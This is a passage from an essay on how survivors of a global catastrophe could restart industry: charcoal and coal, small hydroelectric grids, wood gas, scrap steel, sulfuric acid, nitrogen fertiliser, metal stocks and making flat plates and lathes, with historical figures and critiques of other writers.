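The next table applies the Swedish and Belgo-Mineira rates to societies of different sizes. It uses 20 and 100 kilograms of iron per person, roughly what Britain made in 1800 and 1850.

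| Society | Iron per year | Land at the Swedish rate | Land at the Belgo-Mineira rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, 20 kg each | 200 t | 720 ha | 54 ha |
| 1 million people, 20 kg each | 20,000 t | 72,000 ha | 5,400 ha |
| 100 million people, 100 kg each | 10 million t | 36 million ha | 2.7 million ha |

A small society would have enough land to make iron. Even at the Swedish rate, a million people would need a square of woodland only 27 kilometres across. One of the smallest furnaces Castro describes, producing 55 tonnes a day, could supply all of them. If a charcoal worker makes 50 tonnes a year, as Nogueira and colleagues assume, about 280 workers could fuel that furnace at the modern rate of consumption.

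A large society using old methods would struggle to find enough land, because 36 million hectares is over one and a half times the area of Great Britain. Knowledge Problem's *The Industrial Revolution Required More Energy Resources* quotes a similar estimate, that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-19th century would have required woodland covering all of Britain. Britain made a little over 2 million tonnes of iron in 1850. At the Wealden rate of 8 to 10 hectares per tonne, that would have taken roughly 20 million of Great Britain's 23 million hectares. With Brazilian plantations, by contrast, 100 million people would need an area slightly smaller than Belgium.

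Charcoal also limits the size of a furnace. Castro gives its crushing strength as 10 to 80 kilograms per square centimetre, against 130 to 160 for coke, which is coal baked to drive off its gases. In a tall furnace, the load would crush the charcoal at the bottom and block the flow of air. The largest charcoal furnace makes 1,200 tonnes a day and the largest coke furnaces 13,000, but survivors would not need a furnace of either size for a long time.

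Homes would probably use more wood than ironworks. Someone who cooks and heats with wood burns roughly a cubic metre a year, often more in a cold climate, so a million people would need about 200,000 hectares of ordinary woodland for this. Scrap metal would reduce the need to smelt ore in the early decades, but eucalyptus grows at Brazilian rates only in warm, wet places, and a severe nuclear winter could rule it out for years. The first harvest comes six to seven years after planting, so a community with suitable land should plant during the grace period, while it still has other fuel.

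### The coal that remains

Rodriguez thinks survivors would still have plenty of coal. Her example is the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tonnes in 2018, twice what all of Great Britain produced in 1850. She argues that people could get at the coal without particularly advanced technology because it is a surface mine.

Using coal instead of wood would save a great deal of land. Britain mined about 2.4 tonnes of coal per person in 1850. Dartnell reckons that a hectare of coppice provides as much energy in a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal, so replacing that coal with wood would take a quarter to half a hectare per person. Energy Skeptic's *From wood to fossil fueled civilizations* gives a much lower historical yield, at which it took 2 million acres of forest to match 1 million tons of coal a year. At that rate each person would need about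 two hectares. The lower yield seems closer to what ordinary woodland can sustain, while Dartnell's is plausible for well-managed, fast-growing coppice.

It is less clear that survivors could dig much of Rodriguez's coal. Tens of metres of soil and rock cover it, so the Wyoming mine uses explosives, giant shovels and trucks that carry hundreds of tonnes to extract its 100 million tonnes. People with picks and carts could start on the coal already exposed, but after that they would have to move the rock above the rest by hand. At Britain's 1850 rate of use, a million people would need 2.4 million tonnes a year, about as much as 10,000 miners dug at the time.

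Miners would also have to drain water. The Historical Metallurgy Society describes how British miners before the mid-18th century drained their workings with horse-driven pumps and adits, which are tunnels leading out to lower ground. An open pit on a plain has no lower ground nearby to drain into, so it would fill unless someone kept pumping.

Distance may be the largest obstacle to using coal. A pandemic that killed 99% of Wyoming's roughly 600,000 people would leave about 6,000, and without working railways the state's coal would be of little use to anyone else. Wyoming coal also makes poor coke, so it could heat boilers and lime kilns but not replace charcoal in a blast furnace. Survivors around Jharia, in eastern India, would be much better placed, because many people live beside its open pits, some already gather coal there by hand, and the coal is suitable for coke.

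British history suggests that simple mining methods can produce a lot of coal. Clark and Jacks (2007) concluded that Britain's coal output grew in the Industrial Revolution mainly because demand rose, and less because mining technology improved, and that the same growth could have happened at any time before 1760. However, miners have since dug out many of the shallow seams that made this possible. Coal would therefore help some survivors enormously, but the world total of coal reserves is of little use in predicting which ones.

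William MacAskill argues that people should leave easily reached coal in the ground so that it can be used to restart industry after a catastrophe. *Reasons Not to Burn Coal* summarises the argument, and MacAskill has also suggested buying a coal mine to keep it closed. One objection is that governments wouldn't allow this. In the discussion *Should we buy coal mines*, one participant knew of no case in which a government had let environmentalists buy fossil fuels and retire them, and pointed out that Wyoming had accepted financial losses to keep mines open. Another thought that owners would gladly close a mine if they were paid enough, but a government could still prevent the closure.

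*The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* proposes lobbying for a government coal stockpile instead, like the existing American oil reserve. Survivors wouldn't have to mine this coal. But someone would have to seal or compact the piles, because loose coal slowly reacts with air and can catch fire on its own.

MacAskill's proposal to leave coal in the ground as insurance would probably matter little if collapse came in the next few decades, because large working mines would still exist. Closing a mine could even make its coal harder to reach, since American mine owners generally have to refill their pits, while a mine abandoned overnight would still have coal exposed at the surface. The argument is stronger if people keep burning coal for another century or more before a collapse, or if there are several collapses.

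### From a stream to a local grid

A stream is often the best source of electricity for a small community, because it can run day and night and needs no fuel. Its power is:

kilowatts = 9.8 × flow in cubic metres per second × drop in metres × efficiency

Half a cubic metre of water per second, falling four metres through equipment that is 60% efficient, gives about 12 kilowatts, enough to run ten or so small workshop motors or light a few hundred homes.

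The water must first turn a shaft. A carpenter can build a water wheel, but a large one turns only about ten times a minute, while most generators need 1,000 turns or more. Belts, gears or an old vehicle gearbox can increase the speed, with some loss of power. A turbine has smaller curved blades and spins much faster. A workshop that can weld could make a simple one by cutting its blades from steel pipe.

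The shaft then drives a generator, which produces a current by moving a magnet past coils of wire. Car alternators are the easiest to find, but each gives only about a kilowatt, at low voltage. An ordinary industrial motor can produce more power. It works as a generator when a turbine spins it slightly faster than its normal speed, with suitable capacitors connected to magnetise it.

Making a generator from new materials takes copper wire, insulation and iron. Nineteenth-century makers wrapped their wire in cotton and varnished it. They built the iron core from thin sheets, because stray currents overheat a solid block. The generator doesn't need permanent magnets, because iron that has been magnetised before keeps a trace of magnetism, which the machine's own current can build up to full strength. Rodriguez thinks cables and transformers would not be particularly difficult for people who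 had mastered metalworking. This seems right for a few small machines, but making kilometres of even wire and thousands of identical iron sheets calls for the powered rolling and drawing machines of an electrical industry.

If the stream is far from the village, a transformer at the generator can raise the voltage to reduce losses in the line. It consists of two coils on one iron core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of their voltages. Suppose a generator sends 10 kilowatts along a kilometre of copper line whose wires are 16 square millimetres in cross-section. At 230 volts the current is about 43 amperes, and the wires waste some 4 kilowatts as heat. The loss is proportional to the square of the current, so at 2,300 volts, with a tenth of the current, it falls to about 40 watts. A second transformer in the village brings the voltage back down. Survivors could take both transformers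 from existing power poles. Transformers need alternating current, so a generator that makes direct current has to stand near its users.

Someone has to keep the supply of electricity matched to the demand. When several motors stop at once, the turbine speeds up and the voltage can rise enough to damage whatever is still connected. A simple remedy is to use the spare power to heat a tank of water, which people can then use. Fuses and switches let people isolate a fault without cutting power to the whole village.

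Joining two generators takes more care, because their voltages have to match and rise and fall together. Early engineers connected lamps between the two machines and closed the switch when the lamps went dark. It would be better for a community to get one small grid working before trying to connect it to a neighbour's. Restarting a national grid would be far harder, since most large power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps and fans before they can produce any. Small hydroelectric stations are more promising because many can start with little more than a battery.

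A local grid would power a workshop long before it could support a modern way of life. The 12-kilowatt stream would provide about 105,000 kWh a year if it never ran low. Rodriguez estimates that supporting one average American takes about 90,000 kWh a year, including fuel for transport and industry.

### Wood gas for engines

Tractors can't run from a village grid without large batteries, and stored petrol and diesel would spoil within a few years. Wood gas would keep many existing engines working. It is made in a gasifier, a closed metal drum in which wood has too little air to burn completely. The heat breaks the wood down into tarry vapours and charcoal. Most of the tar breaks up as the vapours pass through the hottest part of the fire, and the glowing charcoal turns carbon dioxide and steam into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which are flammable. The gas then goes through a cooler and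 a filter, mixes with air and enters the engine.

Drivers used this method widely in the Second World War. IEA Bioenergy (2022) says that perhaps more than a million trucks, buses, tractors, taxis, motorcycles, boats and trains ran on wood, charcoal, peat, coke or coal. Works That Work's *Cars that run on wood* gives a figure of about a million vehicles in Europe by 1945. The wartime builders had steel, workshops and a functioning state, but the equipment was simple enough for ordinary garages to fit.

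A Dutch builder told Low-tech Magazine (2010) that producing wood gas was not that hard, but producing clean wood gas was. Tar that gets past the filter sticks to the valves and can ruin an engine. The gas also contains less energy than petrol vapour, so a converted engine loses a good part of its power. Carbon monoxide can kill anyone who runs a leaky gasifier indoors. A demonstration unit at the US Forest Service could generate nearly 25 kilowatts of electricity from wood but needed an operator whenever it was running.

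*Wood Gasification* (Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger, 2024) proposes wood gasification as a way to stretch the stocks of petrol and diesel that would remain after a catastrophe had stopped drilling and refining. *Wood gasification in catastrophes* (Williams, Croft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a car could supply its own fuel, using a 2004 Ford Falcon modified to drive a woodchipper and an electrical generator. The chips contained 3.7 times as much energy as it took to produce them, and the car gave a steady 20 kilowatts of electricity. About 27% of the fuel energy would therefore go back into making more chips, which is a large share but leaves a useful surplus.

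The study also estimates that such cars could power the world's water and sanitation services, which use 4% of global electricity, if factories made more woodchippers after the catastrophe. That is doubtful after a collapse, because the factories would probably lack power. A single village with one chipper is a more realistic case. A small gasifier and engine typically use a little over a kilogram of dry wood per kWh, so running 20 kilowatts for ten hours a day would take about 90 tonnes a year, which is the annual growth of about 36 hectares of ordinary woodland. A village with a good stream for hydropower would do better to save its wood gas for ploughing, hauling timber and the weeks when the water runs low.

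## Metals, glass and basic chemicals

Charcoal can heat a furnace to 1,400 °C only if the furnace doesn't melt, so much of industry starts with clay. The list of essential materials is fairly short. *Ammonia* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, cites the scientist Vaclav Smil's four pillars of modern civilisation: cement, steel, plastics and ammonia. Survivors could manage for a long time with lime mortar instead of cement, and with wood, leather and old plastic instead of new plastic. It would be much harder to do without some materials that Smil leaves out, such as firebrick and sulfuric acid.

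### Nine materials, roughly in order

Most of the materials in this table depend on one or more of those above them.

| Material | Raw material | Process | What it needs | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebrick | Clay low in iron and alkalis | Mix with crushed burnt clay, dry slowly, fire at 1,200 °C or more | Kiln | Impure clay softens, damp bricks crack |
| Lime | Limestone, chalk or shells | Heat to 900 °C, add water | Kiln | Uneven heat leaves raw stone |
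| Potash and soda | Wood or seaweed ash, natural soda | Soak ash, strain, boil dry | Barrels, iron pans | Tiny yields |
| Iron and steel | Scrap or ore | Forge or melt scrap, or smelt ore and burn out the extra carbon | Firebrick, blower, charcoal, limestone | Wrong carbon content, copper in the scrap |
| Copper | Old wire and pipe | Melt at 1,085 °C, cast, draw into wire | Crucible, drawing dies | Impurities that reduce conductivity |
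| Glass | Sand, soda or potash, lime | Melt, shape, cool slowly | Firebrick furnace, clay pots | Too little alkali, cracks in cooling |
| Sulfuric acid | Sulfur or pyrite | Burn, then combine the gas with air and water | Lead sheet, nitrogen oxides | Leaks, lost nitrogen oxides |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Air, plus water or lime and charcoal | Combine nitrogen with hydrogen, oxygen or calcium carbide | Electricity, and thick steel vessels for ammonia | Too little power, impure or leaking gas |
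| Rubber | Latex from tropical trees | Set with weak acid, dry, heat with sulfur | Rollers, heated moulds | No trees |

Lime has the widest range of uses. It removes sand from iron ore as slag, stops glass from slowly dissolving in water, and turns soda or potash into the stronger alkalis that soapmakers and papermakers use.

Alkalis are easy to make only in small amounts. A tonne of wood yields roughly a kilogram of potash. A tonne of glass takes about 200 kilograms of soda, or somewhat more potash, so a glassworks using ash would need at least 200 tonnes of wood per tonne of glass, before counting fuel. It could melt old bottles instead, and a few places have natural soda. Everyone else would have to make soda from common salt. The Leblanc process, from the 1790s, does this with sulfuric acid, and the Solvay process, from the 1860s, uses ammonia, most of which it recovers. Large-scale glassmaking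 may therefore have to wait for sulfuric acid or ammonia, which come later in the table.

Rodriguez summarises Dartnell's account of many of these processes but gets some of the chemistry wrong in her draft. She writes that roasting lime and adding water produces quicklime, but adding water to quicklime produces slaked lime. She suggests extracting common salt from wood ash, which mainly yields potash. She also describes making glass by heating sand, but pure sand melts at about 1,700 °C, so anyone who followed her draft would burn a lot of charcoal without melting the sand. Dartnell's own reading list, published by Long Now (2014), is a safer guide. It includes a manual on small-scale lime-burning and five books on building a metal workshop, beginning with a charcoal foundry.

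### Iron and steel from scrap or ore

Steel is iron with a little carbon in it, and the amount of carbon largely determines what the metal is good for. Iron with less than 0.1% carbon is soft and easy to forge. Mild steel, with 0.1 to 0.3%, suits beams, bolts and car bodies. Springs and cutting tools need roughly 0.5 to 1.5%, because steel with that much carbon becomes very hard when heated and cooled quickly. Cast iron, with 2 to 4%, melts easily and fills moulds well, but it cracks under a hammer.

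Making steel from ore takes two main steps. In a blast furnace, burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen from the ore, and the liquid iron absorbs about 4% carbon from the fuel. Steelmakers then have to burn out most of this carbon. Henry Bessemer's converter of 1856 did this by blowing air through the molten iron, and the burning impurities kept the metal liquid without extra fuel. But the early converters made brittle steel from ores that contained phosphorus. It took over 20 years to solve this problem with a lime-based lining, which survivors could read about in a book.

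Much scrap doesn't need melting. A leaf spring from a lorry already has enough carbon to make a good chisel, so a smith only has to heat it, hammer it into shape and harden it. Melting scrap in an electric arc furnace takes about 500 kWh a tonne, less than a tenth of the energy in the charcoal that a modern furnace burns to smelt a tonne of iron. The 12-kilowatt stream from the previous section would supply enough energy in a year to melt about 200 tonnes, but even a small arc furnace draws hundreds of kilowatts while it runs, so it needs a much larger power station.

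A foundry without much electricity can use a cupola, a firebrick shaft in which scrap melts among burning charcoal or coke. The metal absorbs carbon from the fuel, so steel scrap comes out as cast iron. Cast iron is good enough for stoves, pipes and machine frames but useless for springs.

Scrap also contains other metals, and copper from motors and wiring is the worst contaminant because steel containing more than about 0.2 to 0.3% copper tends to crack during hot rolling. Steelmakers burn out most impurities, but this doesn't work for copper because it combines with oxygen less readily than iron does. Chromium and manganese, which survivors would usually want to keep, burn off much more easily and end up in the slag.

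Nickel stays in the steel but is lost through dilution. If a furnace melts one tonne of common stainless steel, which is 8% nickel, with 19 tonnes of plain steel, the result is only 0.4% nickel. That is too little to prevent rust, and there is no practical way to get the nickel back out. *Metal Stocks in Society* (Graedel, 2010), a United Nations review, explains that recyclers can recover copper, lead, gold and platinum at high purity, but can recover the nickel and chromium in stainless steel only as stainless steel.

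Survivors should therefore sort scrap before melting it. A magnet doesn't attract the most common kinds of stainless steel. High-carbon steel throws bushy, bursting sparks from a grinding wheel, while mild steel throws longer, plainer ones. A part's original use is often the best clue to its composition, since bearings, drill bits and springs are made of fairly predictable alloys. None of these tests will detect 0.3% copper, so it is safer to strip out any wiring before melting the scrap.

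For most communities near a town, scrap would be a far better source of metal than ore for several generations. Smelting ore would matter more to people who lived far from any ruins. It would also help steelworks whose scrap contained too much copper, since adding fresh iron dilutes it.

### Sulfuric acid and the lead chamber

Sulfuric acid fills lead-acid batteries, cleans rust from steel, helps refine copper for wire and turns bone or phosphate rock into a fertiliser that plants can absorb quickly.

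Sulfur would be harder to find than it was for the first acid makers. Rodriguez reports that people have already extracted most of the sulfur in easily reached volcanic deposits. Most of today's supply comes from oil refineries and gas plants, which remove sulfur from fuel, and would end when they shut down. Some gas plants, notably in Alberta, have stored large blocks of solid sulfur outdoors, which survivors nearby could use. Others would need pyrite, or fool's gold, a common mineral of iron and sulfur that is also found in coal waste.

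Acid makers have switched from sulfur to pyrite before. In 1838 the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies gave a French company a monopoly on Sicilian sulfur, and when the price rose sharply, British acid makers turned to pyrite. Pure pyrite is 53% sulfur by weight, so a tonne could yield up to 1.6 tonnes of sulfuric acid, compared with 3.1 from a tonne of sulfur.

Rodriguez describes making the acid with chlorine gas and charcoal, but the older lead chamber process needs neither. John Roebuck introduced it in Birmingham in 1746, and it works as follows:

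1. Burning sulfur or roasting pyrite in air produces sulfur dioxide.
2. The gas enters a large chamber lined with lead, together with steam, air and nitrogen oxides.
3. Nitrogen dioxide gives oxygen to the sulfur dioxide, which combines with water to form sulfuric acid. The nitrogen dioxide becomes nitric oxide.
4. The nitric oxide takes up oxygen from the air and turns back into nitrogen dioxide, ready to react again.

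In simplified form, the reactions are:

SO₂ + NO₂ + H₂O → H₂SO₄ + NO

2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

The nitrogen oxides only carry oxygen, so in principle a plant could reuse the same supply indefinitely. But some always escapes with the waste gas or dissolves in the acid, and later plants added towers to recover it. Early makers got their nitrogen oxides from saltpetre, and later ones got them from ammonia.

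Lead suits the job because it melts at only 327 °C and acid of this strength forms a protective layer on it. A chamber 10 metres long, 5 wide and 5 high has 250 square metres of wall, floor and ceiling. Lining it with sheet 3 millimetres thick takes about 8.5 tonnes of lead, the amount in 850 car batteries. Graedel estimates that rich countries have 20 to 150 kilograms of lead in use per person, so a small town would have plenty.

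Lead chambers typically produce sulfuric acid that is 62 to 70% pure, which is stronger than a battery needs. The newer contact process makes purer acid, but it requires very clean gas and a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up), usually a vanadium compound. Survivors could postpone the contact process for a long time. As late as 1946, lead chambers made a quarter of the world's sulfuric acid.

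Pyrite's main disadvantage is that it often contains arsenic, some of which ends up in the acid. In England in 1900, such acid contaminated the sugar that brewers used, and the beer poisoned more than 6,000 people. A works that used pyrite would need to keep its acid away from food and protect its workers from the fumes.

### Nitrogen from the air

Air is mostly nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms come in tightly bound pairs that plants can't split. Bacteria on the roots of beans and clover can, so farms can manage without a fertilizer factory, although they grow less food. All industrial methods of turning nitrogen into compounds that plants can use take a lot of energy. The electricity figures below are converted from estimates for the 1920s in *1921–2021* (Rouwenhorst, Travis and Lefferts, 2022), a history of ammonia made with hydropower.

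| Method | Highest temperature | Pressure | Electricity per tonne of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric arc | Over 3,000 °C | Normal | 62,000 kWh |
| Cyanamide | About 2,000 °C | Normal | 14,000 kWh |
| Ammonia, with hydrogen from water | 400 to 650 °C | 200 to 1,000 times normal | 16,000 kWh |

The arc process, which Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde developed in Norway from 1903, blows air through a disc-shaped electric arc. At best, 4 to 5% of the gas leaves as nitric oxide. Factories used water and lime to turn the nitric oxide into calcium nitrate, a solid fertiliser. The process needs no catalyst or high pressure, but it uses about four times as much electricity as competing processes.

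In the cyanamide process, an electric furnace turns lime and either coke or charcoal into calcium carbide. Workers grind the carbide and heat it to about 1,000 °C in oxygen-free nitrogen, and the reaction then produces enough heat to sustain itself. Farmers can spread the product, calcium cyanamide, directly on their fields. The process took a lot of labour, but 35 plants were fixing 325,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year this way by 1918. Farmers in Japan distrusted the dirty, dusty powder and thought it would poison their crops, so manufacturers there turned it into ammonia and then, with sulfuric acid, into ammonium sulfate.

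If all the power from a 12-kilowatt stream were used to fix nitrogen for a year, it could fix about 1.7 tonnes with an electric arc or 7.5 tonnes as cyanamide. At 100 kilograms of nitrogen a hectare, the arc would supply enough for 17 hectares and cyanamide enough for 75.

The Haber–Bosch process makes ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen. It needs a catalyst because the two gases otherwise hardly react below several thousand degrees. Iron catalysts work only when hot, but heat also favours the breakdown of ammonia, so the plant has to compensate with very high pressure. Even then, most early designs turned no more than about 20% of the gas into ammonia on each pass, so the plant condensed the ammonia and pumped the remaining gas through again.

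Making the hydrogen takes over 90% of the energy needed to produce ammonia. Factories that made hydrogen from coal needed extensive equipment to purify the gas, but electricity can split water into oxygen and fairly pure hydrogen. Plants that used this method had about 30% of the world's ammonia capacity in 1930, according to Rouwenhorst and colleagues. One at Rjukan in Norway started in 1928 with 165 megawatts of power and 150 electrolysers to split the water, Modern Power Systems reports. Survivors could start smaller. Luigi Casale's plant at Terni, in Italy, made about two tonnes of ammonia a day in 1922, which would have taken about 1.1 megawatts. That is over ninety times the power of the village stream, but the plant could supply enough ammonia to fertilise 6,000 hectares at the same rate.

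Some of the hardest work in developing the ammonia process is already done. Alwin Mittasch, who led the search for a catalyst at the German company BASF, estimated that he had tested about 20,000 compounds by 1920. His team found that iron with small amounts of other substances worked, and many textbooks now describe this catalyst.

The machinery would be a bigger obstacle. At BASF, hot hydrogen seeped into the reactors' steel and weakened it until the reactors failed. Carl Bosch eventually gave the reactor an inner wall to hold the gas and an outer wall to hold the pressure, with small holes in the outer wall to let stray hydrogen escape. BASF also needed compressors that could run for months without leaking. It took four years to get from Fritz Haber's laboratory demonstration in 1909 to a working factory, and Krupp, Germany's leading gunmaker, built the first large reactors.

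Cyanamide is therefore probably the better choice for a society that has only just regained electrical industry. Rouwenhorst and colleagues say that ammonia plants using hydropower cost less to build than either of the older types, but builders in the 1920s could buy forged steel cylinders and compressors. An ammonia plant would cost much more for a society that had to make that equipment first.

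### Materials from only a few places

Rubber would be one of the first imports survivors missed. Most natural rubber comes from South-East Asia, and the trees need a wet tropical climate and about six years of growth before anyone can tap them. People elsewhere could cut seals and shoe soles from old tyres. They could also grow Russian dandelions, which have a little rubber in their roots, as the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. The Soviet Union also made synthetic rubber from alcohol. Even a perfect process would need 1.7 tonnes of alcohol for each tonne of butadiene, the main ingredient, and making that much alcohol takes about 5.5 tonnes of grain. Each tonne of rubber would therefore use enough grain to feed over 20 people for a year.

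Phosphate is less urgent but harder to replace, because every crop needs phosphorus. Morocco and Western Sahara have about 70% of the known reserves of phosphate rock. Rodriguez doesn't expect phosphorus to limit farming for several centuries, which may be true of the world total but wouldn't help a region that can't trade. Farmers there could return manure, human waste and crushed bones to the soil, and treating the bones with sulfuric acid would make them release phosphorus faster. Slag from steelworks that use phosphorus-rich ore also makes good fertiliser. These substitutes mostly need labour and transport, and they work better in villages than in cities, where people have to haul the waste out to the fields.

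Several alloying metals come mainly from one or two countries: tungsten from China, niobium from Brazil, cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and much of the chromium from South Africa. Graedel gives rough figures for the amounts in use per person in rich countries, including 7 to 50 kilograms of chromium, 2 to 4 of nickel and about 1 of tungsten. At that rate, ten million people would inherit some 10,000 tonnes of tungsten, though much of it would be scattered through small tools. Plain carbon steel can replace tungsten steel in a lathe, but it softens when it gets hot, so the machinist has to cut at less than half the speed. Paint or zinc can replace chromium as protection against rust, but they need regular upkeep. Losing these alloying metals would slow a basic or electrical industry but not stop it.

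### Would depleted ores prevent recovery?

The astronomer Fred Hoyle made the classic argument in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that with coal, oil and high-grade ores gone, no species could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology again. He called the climb "a one-shot affair". Some rich deposits have run out. Peru's Chincha Islands had 12.5 million tonnes of guano, bird droppings prized as fertiliser, and exporters took all of it within a few decades in the 19th century.

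*Running Out* (Kirsch, 2020) argues the opposite in a discussion of present-day shortages. Virtually all the metal that people have ever mined remains available after use, whereas burning fuel consumes it. Cities would also be a richer source of metal than most ores. Copper mines now commonly dig rock that is less than 1% copper, while old electrical wire is nearly pure copper.

How long the metal would last depends on how much there is per person and how much each person uses. *Steel all over the world*, a study of about 200 countries, finds that the amount of steel in use levels off at around 13 tonnes per person. Graedel puts copper in use at 140 to 300 kilograms per person in rich countries and 30 to 40 in others. Worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* reports that new products used 209 kilograms of steel per person worldwide in 2025. The International Copper Association (2017) estimates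 that over 26 million tonnes of copper went into use in 2015, or about 3.5 kilograms per person. US Geological Survey figures give a similar 3.2 kilograms of refined copper per person for 2019.

The following table applies these figures to ten million people, assuming that they use metal at today's average rate, can collect all of it and melt each piece only once.

| Situation | Steel | Copper |
|---|---|---|
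| Rich country, everyone alive | 62 years | 40 to 86 years |
| Rich country, machinery and vehicles only | 13 years | – |
| Poorer country, everyone alive | 10 years | 9 to 11 years |
| Rich region, the ten million are the last 1% | 6,200 years | 4,000 to 8,600 years |

Survivors would probably need much less steel each year than people use today. At 20 kilograms per person a year, as in Britain in about 1800, the supply would last 650 years instead of 62. If people also recovered 80% of the metal each time a product wore out, they could use a total of five times the original stock (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)).

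The larger numbers probably overstate how much metal could be reused. About 10 of the 13 tonnes of steel per person are in buildings and other structures, much of it inside concrete or still supporting a roof. If everyone has survived, people will want to keep most of their metal where it is. In 2015, discarded products contained about 12 million tonnes of copper, less than half of what went into new ones. Landfills are also a poor source. Graedel cites estimates of 850 million tonnes of iron in American landfills and 225 million tonnes of copper in landfills worldwide, but knows of no significant case of anyone recovering this metal.

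*Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) argues more generally that scattered materials can be collected, sorted and purified, but only slowly, and that above a certain rate of use, an economy running on renewable energy disperses them faster than it can recover them. This seems a serious problem for present-day manufacturing, which uses dozens of metals in tiny amounts. It is much less serious for a few million people making ploughs and motors, because they would use little metal and could start with the pieces that are easiest to recover. Blanco and colleagues likewise treat scarcity as depending on how fast a society uses up its stock. In some of their scenarios, a civilisation with modest resources survives repeated collapses because it recovers some of those resources each time.

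Rodriguez guesses that leftover goods would help survivors somewhat more than depleted resources would hinder them, but her range for the combined effect runs from half to one and a half times the original speed of development, so it could slow development or speed it up. The case for a net benefit is stronger for metals alone, at least for basic and electrical industry. Hoyle was writing about another species taking over after humanity, perhaps millions of years later, when no cities would be left to take apart, whereas human survivors would have centuries to salvage metal from them. Thin steel sheet can rust through in decades, but rails, thick beams and copper wire last far longer. Even rust is chemically much the same as iron ore, though survivors with nothing else would need charcoal to smelt it.

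## Machine tools and precision

A part cast in a sand mould can easily be a millimetre out of shape, which is acceptable for a stove but not for a bearing, where the gap between shaft and hole may be only a few hundredths of a millimetre. Machine tools, such as lathes and drills, cut rough metal to the accuracy that working machinery needs. But factories make machine tools with other machine tools, so survivors who had none would need a way to make accurate parts with inaccurate equipment.

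### Three plates

The first thing to make is a flat surface, because a workshop checks most other shapes against one. Rubbing two metal plates together with grit doesn't reliably make them flat because, as Quality Magazine explains, it only makes them match, and a domed plate can match a hollow one perfectly.

Joseph Whitworth, an English engineer, popularised a better method in the 1830s. It takes three iron plates, a hand scraper and some coloured paste:

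1. Spread a thin film of paste on plate A and rub plate B against it. The paste marks B's high spots. Scrape these down, and repeat until the marks cover B evenly.
2. Fit plate C to A in the same way.
3. Rub B and C together. If they don't match, scrape both by equal amounts until they do.
4. Fit A to B, then go round again until every pair matches.

To see why this works, let a, b and c be the height of each plate's middle above its edges, with a negative number for a hollow plate. Two plates fit if their heights add up to zero. With only two plates, any curve will do as long as b = −a. With three, the conditions are:

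a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0

The first two conditions make b and c equal, and the third makes them opposites, so all three must be zero. If A is hollow by 0.1 mm, B and C both come out domed by 0.1 mm. In step 3, they touch in the middle and leave a gap of 0.2 mm at the edges. A twist like a propeller's can remain after these steps if all three plates have it, but giving one plate a quarter turn before comparing it reveals the twist.

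*The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 Royal Society paper, says that making three plates together is the only way to produce a true plane without copying an existing one. The film of paste, a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, limits the accuracy. Weinhoffer notes that the method needs no precision tools, but that wear or a temperature difference of a few degrees can spoil a finished plate. Old workshops therefore saved their best plate until near the end of a job and allowed only about three rubs on it, according to Chest of Books' *Finishing Of Surface Plates*.

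### From a flat plate to a lathe

A straightedge is a long, narrow bar that a worker scrapes flat against the plate. A worker can test a square, which checks right angles, without a second square. The worker holds it against a straight edge, draws a line along its blade, turns it over and draws a second line from the same point. If the lines are 0.2 mm apart at the far end, the blade is out of square by 0.1 mm over that length.

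The lead screw, which moves a lathe's cutter steadily along the work, is harder to make. Henry Maudslay, who built a screw-cutting lathe in London in about 1797, made some of his first screws by pressing a slanted knife into a turning cylinder of soft material. The slant made the cylinder creep forward as it turned, so the knife cut a spiral. He could then pick the best screw and use it to cut others in harder metal.

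A long nut reduces the errors in a screw because it rests on many threads at once. One of Maudslay's screws had 50 threads to the inch and a nut containing 600. If the errors in the threads were independent, averaging over 600 threads would reduce them by a factor of about 24, the square root of 600. But a nut can't correct a screw whose threads are all 1% too far apart, and finding that fault requires a reliable standard of length.

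A workshop with a flat bed and a good screw can build a lathe. The lathe spins the work while a cutter removes any metal that sticks out too far, so even a lumpy bar comes out round. The roundness depends mainly on the bearings that hold the lathe's main shaft, called the spindle. The lathe can also be used to make a better spindle for itself. Gears connect the spindle to the lead screw, which moves the cutter along the work, and changing the gears lets one lead screw cut many different threads. If the lead screw has a thread every 4 mm and turns once for every two turns of the work, the lathe cuts a thread every 2 mm.

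Unlike a lathe, which spins the work, a milling machine spins a toothed cutter while the work moves past it. It makes flat faces, slots and gear teeth. Its parts include screws and shafts made on a lathe, and sliding surfaces scraped flat by hand.

Accuracy historically improved greatly. The figures below are approximate and measure different things, from the roundness of a cylinder to the smallest difference an instrument could detect.

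| Date | Work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1770 | One of James Watt's early steam-engine cylinders | 10 mm out of round |
| 1776 | John Wilkinson's boring mill | 1 mm in a cylinder 1.3 metres across |
| Around 1805 | Maudslay's bench micrometer | Readings to 0.0025 mm |
| 1850s | Whitworth's workshop gauges | Fits to 0.0025 mm |
| 1850s | Whitworth's measuring machine | Differences of 0.000025 mm |
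| Around 1900 | Carl Edvard Johansson's gauge blocks | Lengths to 0.001 mm |

Wilkinson's improvement to the boring mill needed no new science. Earlier mills held the cutter on the end of a long bar, which sagged and followed the irregularities of the casting. He ran the bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. This made cylinders accurate to a millimetre, which was enough for Watt's engine to hold its steam and made efficient steam power practical.

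Accurate measurement also made parts interchangeable. A worker can check a shaft with two fixed gauges, one that must slip over it and one that must not. Any shaft that passes will fit any matching hole, without a craftsman filing the two to suit each other. In the 1820s, John Hall's workshop at Harpers Ferry in the United States made rifles whose parts inspectors could mix up and reassemble. With interchangeable parts, a survivors' workshop could send a spare to a pump several days' journey away without seeing the pump.

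### Gingery's workshop

The American machinist David Gingery went through much of this sequence when he built his own metalworking shop at home in the 1980s, and he described the work in a series of books. He started with a small charcoal furnace, then built a lathe, a shaper, a milling machine and a drill press. Then he made accessories, including a dividing head, which turns a workpiece through equal angles so that the machinist can cut gear teeth.

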